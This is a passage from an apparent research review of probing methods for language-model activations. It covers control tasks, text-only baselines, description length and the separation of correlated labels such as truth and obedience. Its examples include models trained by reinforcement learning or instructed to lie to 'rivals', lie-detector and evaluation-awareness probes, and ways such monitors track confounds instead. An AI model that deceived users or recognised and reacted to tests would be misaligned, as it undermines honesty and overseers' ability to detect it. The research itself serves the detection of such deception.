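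These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Truth is also a property of a whole statement rather than of a word, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to sentences. The random label should still stay the same across whatever unit the probe might memorise. For example, if 100 facts each appear in 10 templates, the researcher can give each fact one random label and use it in all 10. High accuracy on these labels would mean that the probe recognises individual facts. If the researcher then puts all 10 versions of each fact in either the training set or the test set, the probe can no longer score well by memorising facts, and control accuracy should fall to chance.

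Some recent studies have redesigned the control this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

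*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Some properties don't need such a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-based control tasks do not suit probes that count the characters in a word, because a token's identity alone gives a probe no way to count its characters. This argument is convincing as long as the probe is tested on words it wasn't trained on.

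Many studies use a weaker control and shuffle the training labels example by example. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 for its final answers to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was 87.98% accurate, while the same probe trained on random labels was 28.24% accurate. The paper concludes that the probe reads out existing information rather than doing extra computation. But shuffled labels have no relation to the questions, so any probe trained on them, even one that could work out the answers itself, will score near chance on held-out data almost by construction. The control therefore can't rule out that the attention probe did extra computation. This is a serious concern here because a linear probe, which can compute much less, was only 31.85% accurate.

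### The same model with random weights

A probe can do well even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, because random layers usually turn different inputs into different vectors and so preserve much of what the input contains. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the output. The probe was 96.3% accurate, compared with 97.2% for a linear probe on the first layer of the trained model.

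Later studies have found larger gaps. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) randomised all of GPT-2's weights. The accuracy of a linear probe for parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, still well above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common label. The gap depends partly on which weights the researcher randomises, so a report should specify them. Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, which already contain much of the information about parts of speech.

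*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applied this control to truth probes. Four kinds of probe, trained on statements about animals, had an AUC of 1.0 at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had random weights, their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. The paper concludes that pretraining produces the truth direction. The experiment shows that training produced the difference the probes detect between these statements, but it doesn't show that the difference is whether they are true.

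A single random network gives only one baseline score, which may be unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore trained probes for sentiment on 100 random versions of BERT, an early language model, and compared the trained model's score with the distribution of their scores. The paper argues that comparing a probe with random guessing fails to separate structure the model computes from structure already present in the input. The relevant measure is how far the trained model's score exceeds those of the random models.

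### Baselines that use only the text

The most common text-only baseline, TF-IDF, counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. The researcher then trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, on these weighted counts, using the same examples and labels as the probe.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A probe at layer 11 identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy. That is 53 points higher than the accuracy with shuffled labels (10.6%), but only 9 points higher than that of TF-IDF (54.6%).

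Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, had a language model write pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, where only one text in each pair expressed a concept such as ambition. Their linear probe for ambition was 91% accurate at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomised the labels or the inputs. It was still 78% when they compressed the activations so that the probe had only 40 weights, too few to memorise thousands of examples. They concluded that the probes themselves were not learning the concepts. But a probe was already 87% accurate on the average of the input word vectors, before any layer had combined information across words. Word choice alone can therefore account for most of the result.

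Abdelwahab and colleagues respond that averaging fails on longer texts. In 32-sentence stories with only two sentences expressing ambition, the average over all the words so far no longer showed where ambition appeared, but the activation of the latest word did. This comparison is biased against word-based explanations because the average includes many irrelevant sentences. Counting the words in the current sentence would be a better test.

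Some concepts are much easier to detect from vocabulary than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF baseline had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It did worse on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" mislead a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. The baseline's AUC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000, so giving it fewer examples than the probe would exaggerate the probe's advantage.

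The researcher should also try more than one text-only classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, word pairs, short character sequences and text length, and compared its probes with the best of the four. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for a text's authorship, also uses 14 surface statistics and a detector of AI-edited text based on a separate language model. A separate text encoder is a demanding baseline because it can use grammar and meaning as well as vocabulary. If it matches the probe, general language processing is enough to recover the label, and the probe's score is not evidence of anything particular to the model under study. That model may still represent the concept, since the encoder may represent it too.

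*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probes for moral content to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points. Even a perfect probe cannot reach a fixed margin like this if the baseline is nearly perfect. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, TF-IDF detected sycophantic answers to factual questions in Gemma-3-12B with an AUC of 0.97. In such cases, the researcher needs a dataset with fewer verbal clues rather than a better probe.

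The baseline should also have access to all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene. Probes applied before the model reasoned did only slightly better than a TF-IDF classifier, while those applied afterwards did much better. *Why2Speak* infers that the decision forms during the reasoning. But the classifier was given only the prompt, and a fair comparison for the later probes would also include the reasoning text.

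### New topics and formats

A probe and a text-only classifier may score equally well on familiar data for different reasons, and testing both on new kinds of data can reveal the difference. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained an attention probe and a word-statistics classifier on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe. This gap is better evidence for the probe than an equal gap on more synthetic conversations would be, because the test conversations did not come from the generator that produced the training data.

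*Represented but misread* holds out whole source groups rather than random examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that their test accuracy may overstate how well the probes generalise, because one language model wrote all their examples from the same prompts.

A probe should be tested separately on new topics and new formats. A truth probe trained on statements about cities can be tested on statements about medicine with the same sentence structure, and then on questions and answers about cities. If the researcher changes both at once and the probe fails, they can't tell whether it relied on the topic's vocabulary or on the sentence form.

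### Can activations contain more information than the text?

The sycophancy study's probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC 0.03 to 0.08 higher than TF-IDF. The study concluded that the activations contain some information beyond the text, but strictly speaking this is impossible, because the model computes its activations from the text. Any extra information must be information in the text that word counts miss.

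Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, developed this point into a general objection to probing. By the data-processing inequality, processing an input cannot add information about a label. If x is a text, h its activations and Y the label, then

I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

If the model never maps two different texts to the same activations, we can in principle reconstruct x from h. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because activations are long vectors of real numbers and two texts are extremely unlikely to produce identical ones. Under this assumption the two sides are equal, meaning that the activations contain exactly as much information about truth as the text does. This is also true of any other model that satisfies the assumption, including one with random weights.

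On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task. Researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information. They should not penalise memorisation, because learning what individual words mean is partly memorisation. But with a perfect probe, the result would depend only on the language, not on the model. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying ease of extraction. They note that it lacks a formal definition, except possibly in the theory of usable information. A linear probe measures one kind of ease, linearly usable information.

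They also proposed an alternative to control tasks. A control function c removes something from the representation, and the gain is the information lost as a result:

G = I(h; Y) − I(c(h); Y)

Their function c replaced each word's activation in BERT with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. For parts of speech, BERT's gain was positive in only 5 of 11 languages, and the largest gain was 8.8% of the labels' entropy. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in all 11 languages but never exceeded about 12%. Some estimates for parts of speech were negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish, although the true gain cannot be below zero. The probes had failed to extract information that BERT's activations must have contained, which again shows that ease of extraction matters in practice.

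### Minimum description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But they do not start with a trained probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to obtain one.

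The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those examples and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

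where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one.

For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes one bit per label. With one representation, the probe's log-loss on the next three blocks is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, so the code takes 100 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 230 bits. With another, the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the code takes 370 bits. The two probes perform equally well on the last block, after training on 400 labels, but the second does worse when trained on only 100 or 200.

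The variational code counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and minimises

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

where α is a distribution over the weights agreed in advance and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the divergence between them, is the cost of sending the weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap. The second term is the cost of the labels.

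Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control labels, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in 8 of 10 probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real task in all 10.

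Description length also helped to distinguish trained from random networks. For parts of speech at the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. But the online and variational codes sometimes gave different results. For the task of deciding whether two phrases referred to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

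Description length avoids the data-processing objection because it depends on how quickly a probe learns. Two representations with the same information can therefore have very different description lengths. Rival probes still need a common target.

### Do the controls agree?

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this by running control tasks on trained and random versions of GPT-2. If the assumption were right, control accuracy would be about the same on both, but it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on its capacity to memorise.

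Differences in selectivity between models or layers are hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer. That would lower control accuracy and so raise selectivity, whether or not the second layer represents parts of speech better.

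Selectivity adds even less when comparing two rival probes at the same layer. If the probes are of the same kind and use the same prompts and control labels, they have the same control accuracy, and subtracting it from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. Selectivity therefore cannot show which probe is better, though it can show that a probe is good enough to include in the comparison.

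*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argues that selectivity and the gain from a control function are nearly equivalent. If we measure both by log-loss, their errors have the same form, apart from constants. Each error is how far the main probe falls short of the best possible predictor, minus the corresponding shortfall for the control probe. In a review, Belinkov accepts that the equivalence holds both theoretically and empirically.

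The evidence that the two criteria agree is weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages by each criterion, and the rank correlations between the two were only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion have a similar correlation, but those correlations were also below 0.18. Their derivation also assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. This is true of labels drawn afresh for every example, but not of Hewitt and Liang's labels, because each word has a fixed label and the activations identify the word.

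### Why a rival concept can pass every control

High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes the target property when a competing property is correlated with the target property. In such cases, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

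The supposed truth probe that has learned to detect how probable a statement is could pass several checks. It would count as selective, because probability doesn't predict random labels and its accuracy would collapse if each fact were given one. It would also fail on a network with random weights, which has not learned which statements are probable. It could easily beat TF-IDF, since word counts are a poor guide to the probability of a whole statement. It would continue to do well on new topics and in new formats as long as true statements were still more probable than false ones. Its description length could also be short, since a few examples may be enough to find a direction for probability.

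The probe would therefore pass every test in this section without detecting truth. These controls can rule out memorisation and simple verbal clues, but distinguishing truth from a correlated concept requires examples where the two differ, such as probable falsehoods and improbable truths.

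## Can the data tell the rival concepts apart?

A probe learns what to detect only from its training labels. If truth and obedience have the same label on every training example, changing the classifier, layer or penalty cannot establish that the result is a truth probe rather than an obedience probe. The claims a researcher can make depend on how often the two labels disagree in both the training data and the test data.

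### The disagreement arithmetic

Suppose two labels, A and B, are each positive for half of the examples and agree on 90% of them. A probe that reads A perfectly and ignores B still has an AUC of 0.90 for B. A probe that reads B perfectly would have the same AUC if 10% of the B labels were wrong, so the AUC alone can't distinguish a rival concept from label noise.

More generally, if a score depends only on A and has an AUC of r for A, and the labels agree on a share a of the examples, then

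AUC for B = r − (1 − a)(2r − 1)

On the examples where the labels disagree, B is the opposite of A, so the two AUCs sum to 1. For r = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the AUCs for A and B are 0.80 and 0.20 on these examples, but 0.80 and 0.74 on the whole dataset. The examples where the labels agree cannot distinguish the concepts, and including them shrinks the gap between the AUCs from 0.60 to 0.06.

The pattern also holds at lower levels of agreement. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes trained on one concept scored at chance on unrelated concepts. Probes trained on one value of a concept scored below chance on its other values, because an example cannot have two values of the same concept.

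A dataset of 1,000 examples with 90% agreement contains only 100 disagreements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests checking the dataset's size before running such a test. To expect n disagreements at an agreement rate of a, a researcher needs at least n/(1 − a) examples. For 25 disagreements, this is 250 examples at 90% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. At 100% agreement, no dataset is large enough. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee a useful result, because with 25 disagreements split about evenly between the two kinds, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12.

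### Perfect aliasing: allies and rivals

Two labels are perfectly aliased when they agree on all the data used to fit a probe. Dylan Jayabahu introduces the term in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and studies aliasing with a game in which a language model should tell a secret to allies and lie about it to rivals. The prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The prompt also gives a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and both the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial. Each trial has four labels, shown here for a secret bit of 1.

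| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the letter for that answer is the earlier (0) or later (1) of the two in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's answer | The bit the model actually reports | varies | varies |

On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer are always equal, so fitting a probe to either label is the same optimisation and gives the same weights. On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so this probe's AUCs for the two labels must sum to 1. Jayabahu confirmed this for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, with a largest deviation of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the result follows from the labels, so the check only tests the code.

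The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Afterwards, it answered falsely on every rival trial. Logistic regression probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. At the final layer, truth probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. Truth probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials had an AUC of 1.000 in all three runs.

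The mixed-fitted probes still decoded this bit perfectly, so training had not taught the model to discard it, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that the model had learned to either hide or discard the truth. The probes cannot have worked by combining the prescribed answer with whether the user was an ally, because truth is the product of the two, like the colour of an Othello disc, and a linear probe cannot compute that product. They also aren't the ally-fitted probes with the sign reversed, since the directions would then have a cosine similarity of −1, and Jayabahu measured about +0.53 at the final layer.

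Perfect aliasing leaves open which concept the probe will follow on new data. To see why, suppose truth moves activations by +u or −u and the prescribed answer moves them by +v or −v. On ally trials the signs match, so a difference-of-means probe has the direction 2(u + v). On rival trials the signs are opposite, and changing the true bit from 0 to 1 moves the activation by 2(u − v). The score therefore changes by

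2(u + v) · 2(u − v) = 4(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

The probe tracks whichever concept moves the activations further. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) derives this formula for a different pair of concepts. Logistic regression also accounts for noise in the activations, so the formula applies only loosely to Jayabahu's probes. In the Gemma model, though, ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed the order only in later ones, as we would expect if the prescribed answer became more prominent near the output. Two other models learned to give all rivals the same bit regardless of the truth, and their ally-fitted probes had final-layer AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

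### Limits of the ally and rival experiment

The two kinds of probe differed in training set size as well as in whether their training labels disagreed. The mixed-fitted probes had 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.006, because it would normally pull an AUC towards 0.5 rather than 0. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from separating the labels and how much from having more examples, or examples that resembled the test data.

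A more serious limit is that the prompt stated the bit. The mixed-fitted probe could read it by layer 4 of 42, so it may have read a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. The rule was sometimes reversed, so the position of the larger number did not reveal the bit. Mixed-fitted probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying.

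However, the model in that version was only instructed, not trained, to deceive rivals. It lied in 54.5% of trials with rivals and answered correctly in 73.3% of trials with allies. Three attempts to train a model to play this version with reinforcement learning failed. The result for a reliably deceptive model therefore depends on a setup in which the prompt states a bit and the answer is a single letter.

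### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare probes across conditions, such as different prompts or stages of training. They can refit the probe in each condition, or fit it once and freeze its weights. A change in a refitted probe's score may come from the activations or the probe's weights, whereas a change in a frozen probe's score on comparable test cases must come from the activations.

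Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. He fitted a truth probe on ally trials under one wording, froze it, and scored it on rival trials under the other 14. Its AUC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he refitted the probe on ally trials for each wording, its AUC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. For the wording with the largest gap between the two probes, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so no test on ally trials could have shown which one to trust as a truth probe.

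Noël found that probes for whether a model represents that someone is testing it also depend on wording. Only 27.3% of the variation in the fitted directions was common to all his prompts. Most of the rest was specific to the wording that announced a test (39.9%) or suggested ordinary use (31.5%). A researcher who changes the prompts and refits the probe may therefore be comparing two quite different directions.

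But freezing a probe doesn't show what it detects. Jayabahu's frozen probe was fitted only on ally trials, and it could have tracked the prescribed answer instead. A frozen probe can also miss information that a new probe could find. When he applied mixed-fitted probes from the stated-bit game to the version with an inferred bit, the AUC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Researchers should report both the frozen and refitted scores. If the data separate the labels, a low frozen score with a high refitted score suggests that the concept is still decodable, but along a different direction.

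### When the truth is the opposite of the output

Aliasing can also occur with the sign reversed. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) asked whether activations reveal the right answer when a model deliberately gives a wrong one. If a question has only two options, the right answer is always the opposite of the lie. A probe can then find it by negating the model's output, without access to what the model knows, and one such probe scored 0.985.

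Dingeto checked whether a probe depended on the output in this way by fitting it on trials where the model answered honestly and testing it on trials where the model concealed the answer. The output matches the truth on honest trials and contradicts it on concealing ones, so a probe that relied only on the output should have fallen almost to zero, as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did. The two-option probe dropped only to chance. This discredits the 0.985 as evidence of concealed knowledge, but it doesn't quite establish that the probe relied on the output. The probe could have relied on a mixture of truth and output, or its direction could simply have failed to transfer.

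A different method passed the test. For each question, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct one, then averages these differences over many questions to get a direction. On a new question, it picks the option whose activation scores highest along that direction. Dingeto used it on questions with more than two options and varied the position of the correct one. With four options, someone who knew only that the model's output was wrong would guess the right answer a third of the time. Across eight models told to deceive, the method identified the right answer with 70 to 87% balanced accuracy on questions the model could answer correctly, but only 28 to 40% on those it couldn't.

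### Crossing the labels

The most direct remedy is crossed data, which contain every combination of the rival labels. For two yes-or-no concepts, there are four kinds of example. If all four are equally common, the labels are statistically independent, so a probe whose output matches one label exactly has an AUC of 0.5 for the other.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this design to probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova added chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark to stand in for informal tests. The table gives the share of prompts that a logistic regression probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B labelled as tests.

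| Probe fitted on | Benchmark questions | Chats in benchmark format | Informal tests | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 7.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Both rows used the same model, layer and type of classifier, so the difference in results came from the data. The first probe clearly followed format. It's less clear that the second detects whether the prompt is a test, because crossing format with context doesn't separate context from source or length. Both kinds of chat came from one collection, ShareGPT, while all the informal tests came from another, MuTual, and were also shorter. The opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence that it belongs to a benchmark, so the probe may have scored perfectly on informal tests by learning to recognise the collection.

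Counterfactual pairs control for many such differences at once. The researcher writes two versions of one text that differ only in the concept of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits its probe on 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one is worded as a test and the other as ordinary use. Because the pairs match in style, length and topic, the paper argues that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. That is reasonable for style, length and topic, but the concept and the words that express it still always change together. Noël's prompts also had identical tasks, and his directions still varied greatly with the wording. Pairs are therefore more useful when the researcher expresses the concept in many different ways.

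### Answer codes and the model's mistakes

A probe placed just before the answer may detect the word the model is about to write. Randomising the answer codes separates the answer from the word used to express it. In Jayabahu's game, the correlation furthest from zero between the prescribed answer and the alphabetical order of its letter was −0.048. Lu used a similar control when asking models whether answers were correct, replacing "yes" and "no" with X and Y and averaging over both assignments.

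Counting how often a model chooses each letter can help detect whether it is ignoring the code, but not whether it always reports the same bit, because the letter for that bit keeps changing. Two of Jayabahu's models always reported the same bit on rival trials, and they lied about half the time only because that bit was wrong for half the secrets. Calculating the rate of false answers separately for secrets of 0 and 1 revealed the problem.

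Even with codes, only the model's mistakes can separate the answer it should give from the one it does give. The Gemma model in the main experiment made almost no mistakes, so its ally-fitted probe may have followed either answer.

Lu had four models answer maths questions and questions about film actors, and then judge whether their own answers were correct. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so Lu looked for correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe for correctness on one subject and tested it on these conflicts in the other. The probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. In all eight tests, its AUC for self-judgement was between 0.567 and 0.874, so its AUC for correctness was between 0.126 and 0.433. The probe followed self-judgement more than correctness, even though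 Lu had fitted it without any self-judgement labels.

Lu then gave all four combinations equal weight when estimating the direction for correctness. This should remove the contribution of self-judgement, but the new direction still had an AUC below 0.5 for correctness in all eight tests. One possible reason is that the model's directions for the two concepts overlap. If u is the direction for correctness and v the direction for self-judgement, the average score of rejected correct answers minus that of endorsed wrong ones, measured along u, is 2(‖u‖² − u·v). This is negative when the overlap, u·v, is larger than ‖u‖². Logistic regression on crossed data could instead produce a vector at right angles to v, but Lu tested only differences of means. Another possible reason is that when a model rejects a correct answer, nothing in its activations marks the answer as correct.

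### Concepts that cannot be fully crossed

Some combinations are rare. In Lu's control with X and Y, two of the datasets contained only 13 and 4 correct answers that the model rejected, and the confidence intervals for the tests that used them all included zero. A combination can also be missing altogether. Jayabahu compared whether a prompt told a model to lie with whether the model did lie. If each question appears once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share of trials equal to

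½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 0.029 and 1.000, so the labels agreed on 98.5% of trials. The remaining 1.5% were all lies told despite an honest instruction. The model obeyed the deceptive instruction on all 1,490 trials, and with only one kind of disagreement, no AUC on the disagreements exists.

Other combinations of labels are impossible by definition. In the ally and rival game, any two of the truth, the prescribed answer and the user's role determine the third. A researcher can make each pair uncorrelated, but can't change the prescribed answer while holding both the truth and the role fixed.

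With three of the four combinations, a researcher can still estimate both directions by assuming that the effects of the two concepts add up. For example, if the model rejects no correct answers, subtracting the wrong answers it rejects from the wrong answers it endorses gives the effect of self-judgement, and subtracting the wrong answers it endorses from the correct ones gives the effect of correctness. But the researcher can't check the assumption without the missing combination, and Othello-GPT shows that a concept can depend on the product of two others. If all four combinations exist but in unequal numbers, the researcher can weight them equally, as Lu did, though the smallest group will limit the precision of the estimates. Statistical adjustment for labels that remain correlated also requires some examples where the labels disagree.

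### Does crossing create unnatural inputs?

Crossed data often contain texts that nobody would normally write, such as a request for advice turned into a multiple-choice question. A model might process such texts unusually, so a probe's failure on them might be weak evidence of how it works on ordinary texts. Devbunova had to leave out chats that made no sense as benchmark questions. The rewriting also affected the result by accident. The rewriting model had filled in answers to some of the new questions, and removing them raised the share that the probe labelled as tests from between 55 and 70% to about 94%.

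Researchers can test the objection by rewriting texts without changing the feature in question. When Devbunova rewrote chats in a formal academic style but kept their free-form layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so rewriting alone was not enough to mislead it. Lu avoided rewritten text in the main experiment by using the models' own answers. Those examples are untypical too, because Lu selected only questions with both right and wrong answers, and only confident judgements. If a probe tracks the same concept on both natural and constructed examples where the rival concepts disagree, odd inputs are unlikely to explain the result.

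How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. For a monitor used only on data like its training data, a correlated concept may be a good substitute. A truth probe intended to catch lies has to work when the true answer differs from the prescribed one, and those cases will be rare or absent in its training data if nobody has yet caught the model lying. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of deception, and his experiments don't show how to do without them.

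## What did existing probes turn out to track?

Researchers usually name a probe after its training labels, so they call a probe fitted to true and false statements a truth probe. Several studies have tested such probes on examples where a rival concept has the opposite label, and many of the probes' outputs matched the rival concept's labels. The same probe often passes these tests in one model and fails them in another.

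### Early objections to truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these probes misclassified even negated versions of statements from the training data, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A truth probe should change its answer when a statement is negated, so these probes had probably learned something other than truth.

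In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) criticised a method that looks for truth without labels. The method searches for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy this condition. In one experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method found her opinion instead of the correct answer.

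Later researchers added negated statements to their training data, which addresses the first objection. Using labels partly addresses the second, but a probe can still learn any property that matches the labels.

### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for truth, lies and deception still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal citizen of Orwell's Oceania, and asked 1,486 yes-or-no questions, each put to a persona that would get it wrong. The models also answered every question as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 answers in all.

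They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by default as a helpful assistant. By the ordinary definition, a sincere flat-earther isn't lying, so a probe that tracks the beliefs of the persona the model adopts might be tracking exactly what a lie detector should. They chose their definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood either way.

In the original data, the system prompt gives away the label, since every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. They therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. Three further tests made truth the opposite of one rival at a time:

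- **Likelihood.** A quiz rewards wrong answers, and most of the earlier rounds contain wrong answers. By the final round, the model considered the false answer likelier in every example.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves her reply open.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, or in other examples in parentheses. The correct sum appears in the wrong kind of bracket and an incorrect sum in the right kind.

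In these three tests, an AUC near 0 for truth means that the probe follows the rival. The table gives the AUC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Its first nine rows show results for earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Against likelihood | Against persona belief | Against compliance |
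|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, main direction of variation | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
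| Role-play with a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
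| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes usually ranked the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one. The ninth, fitted to the question "Are you being deceptive?", did not, but it ranked answers in the wrong order on the original prompts and on every example about Nora.

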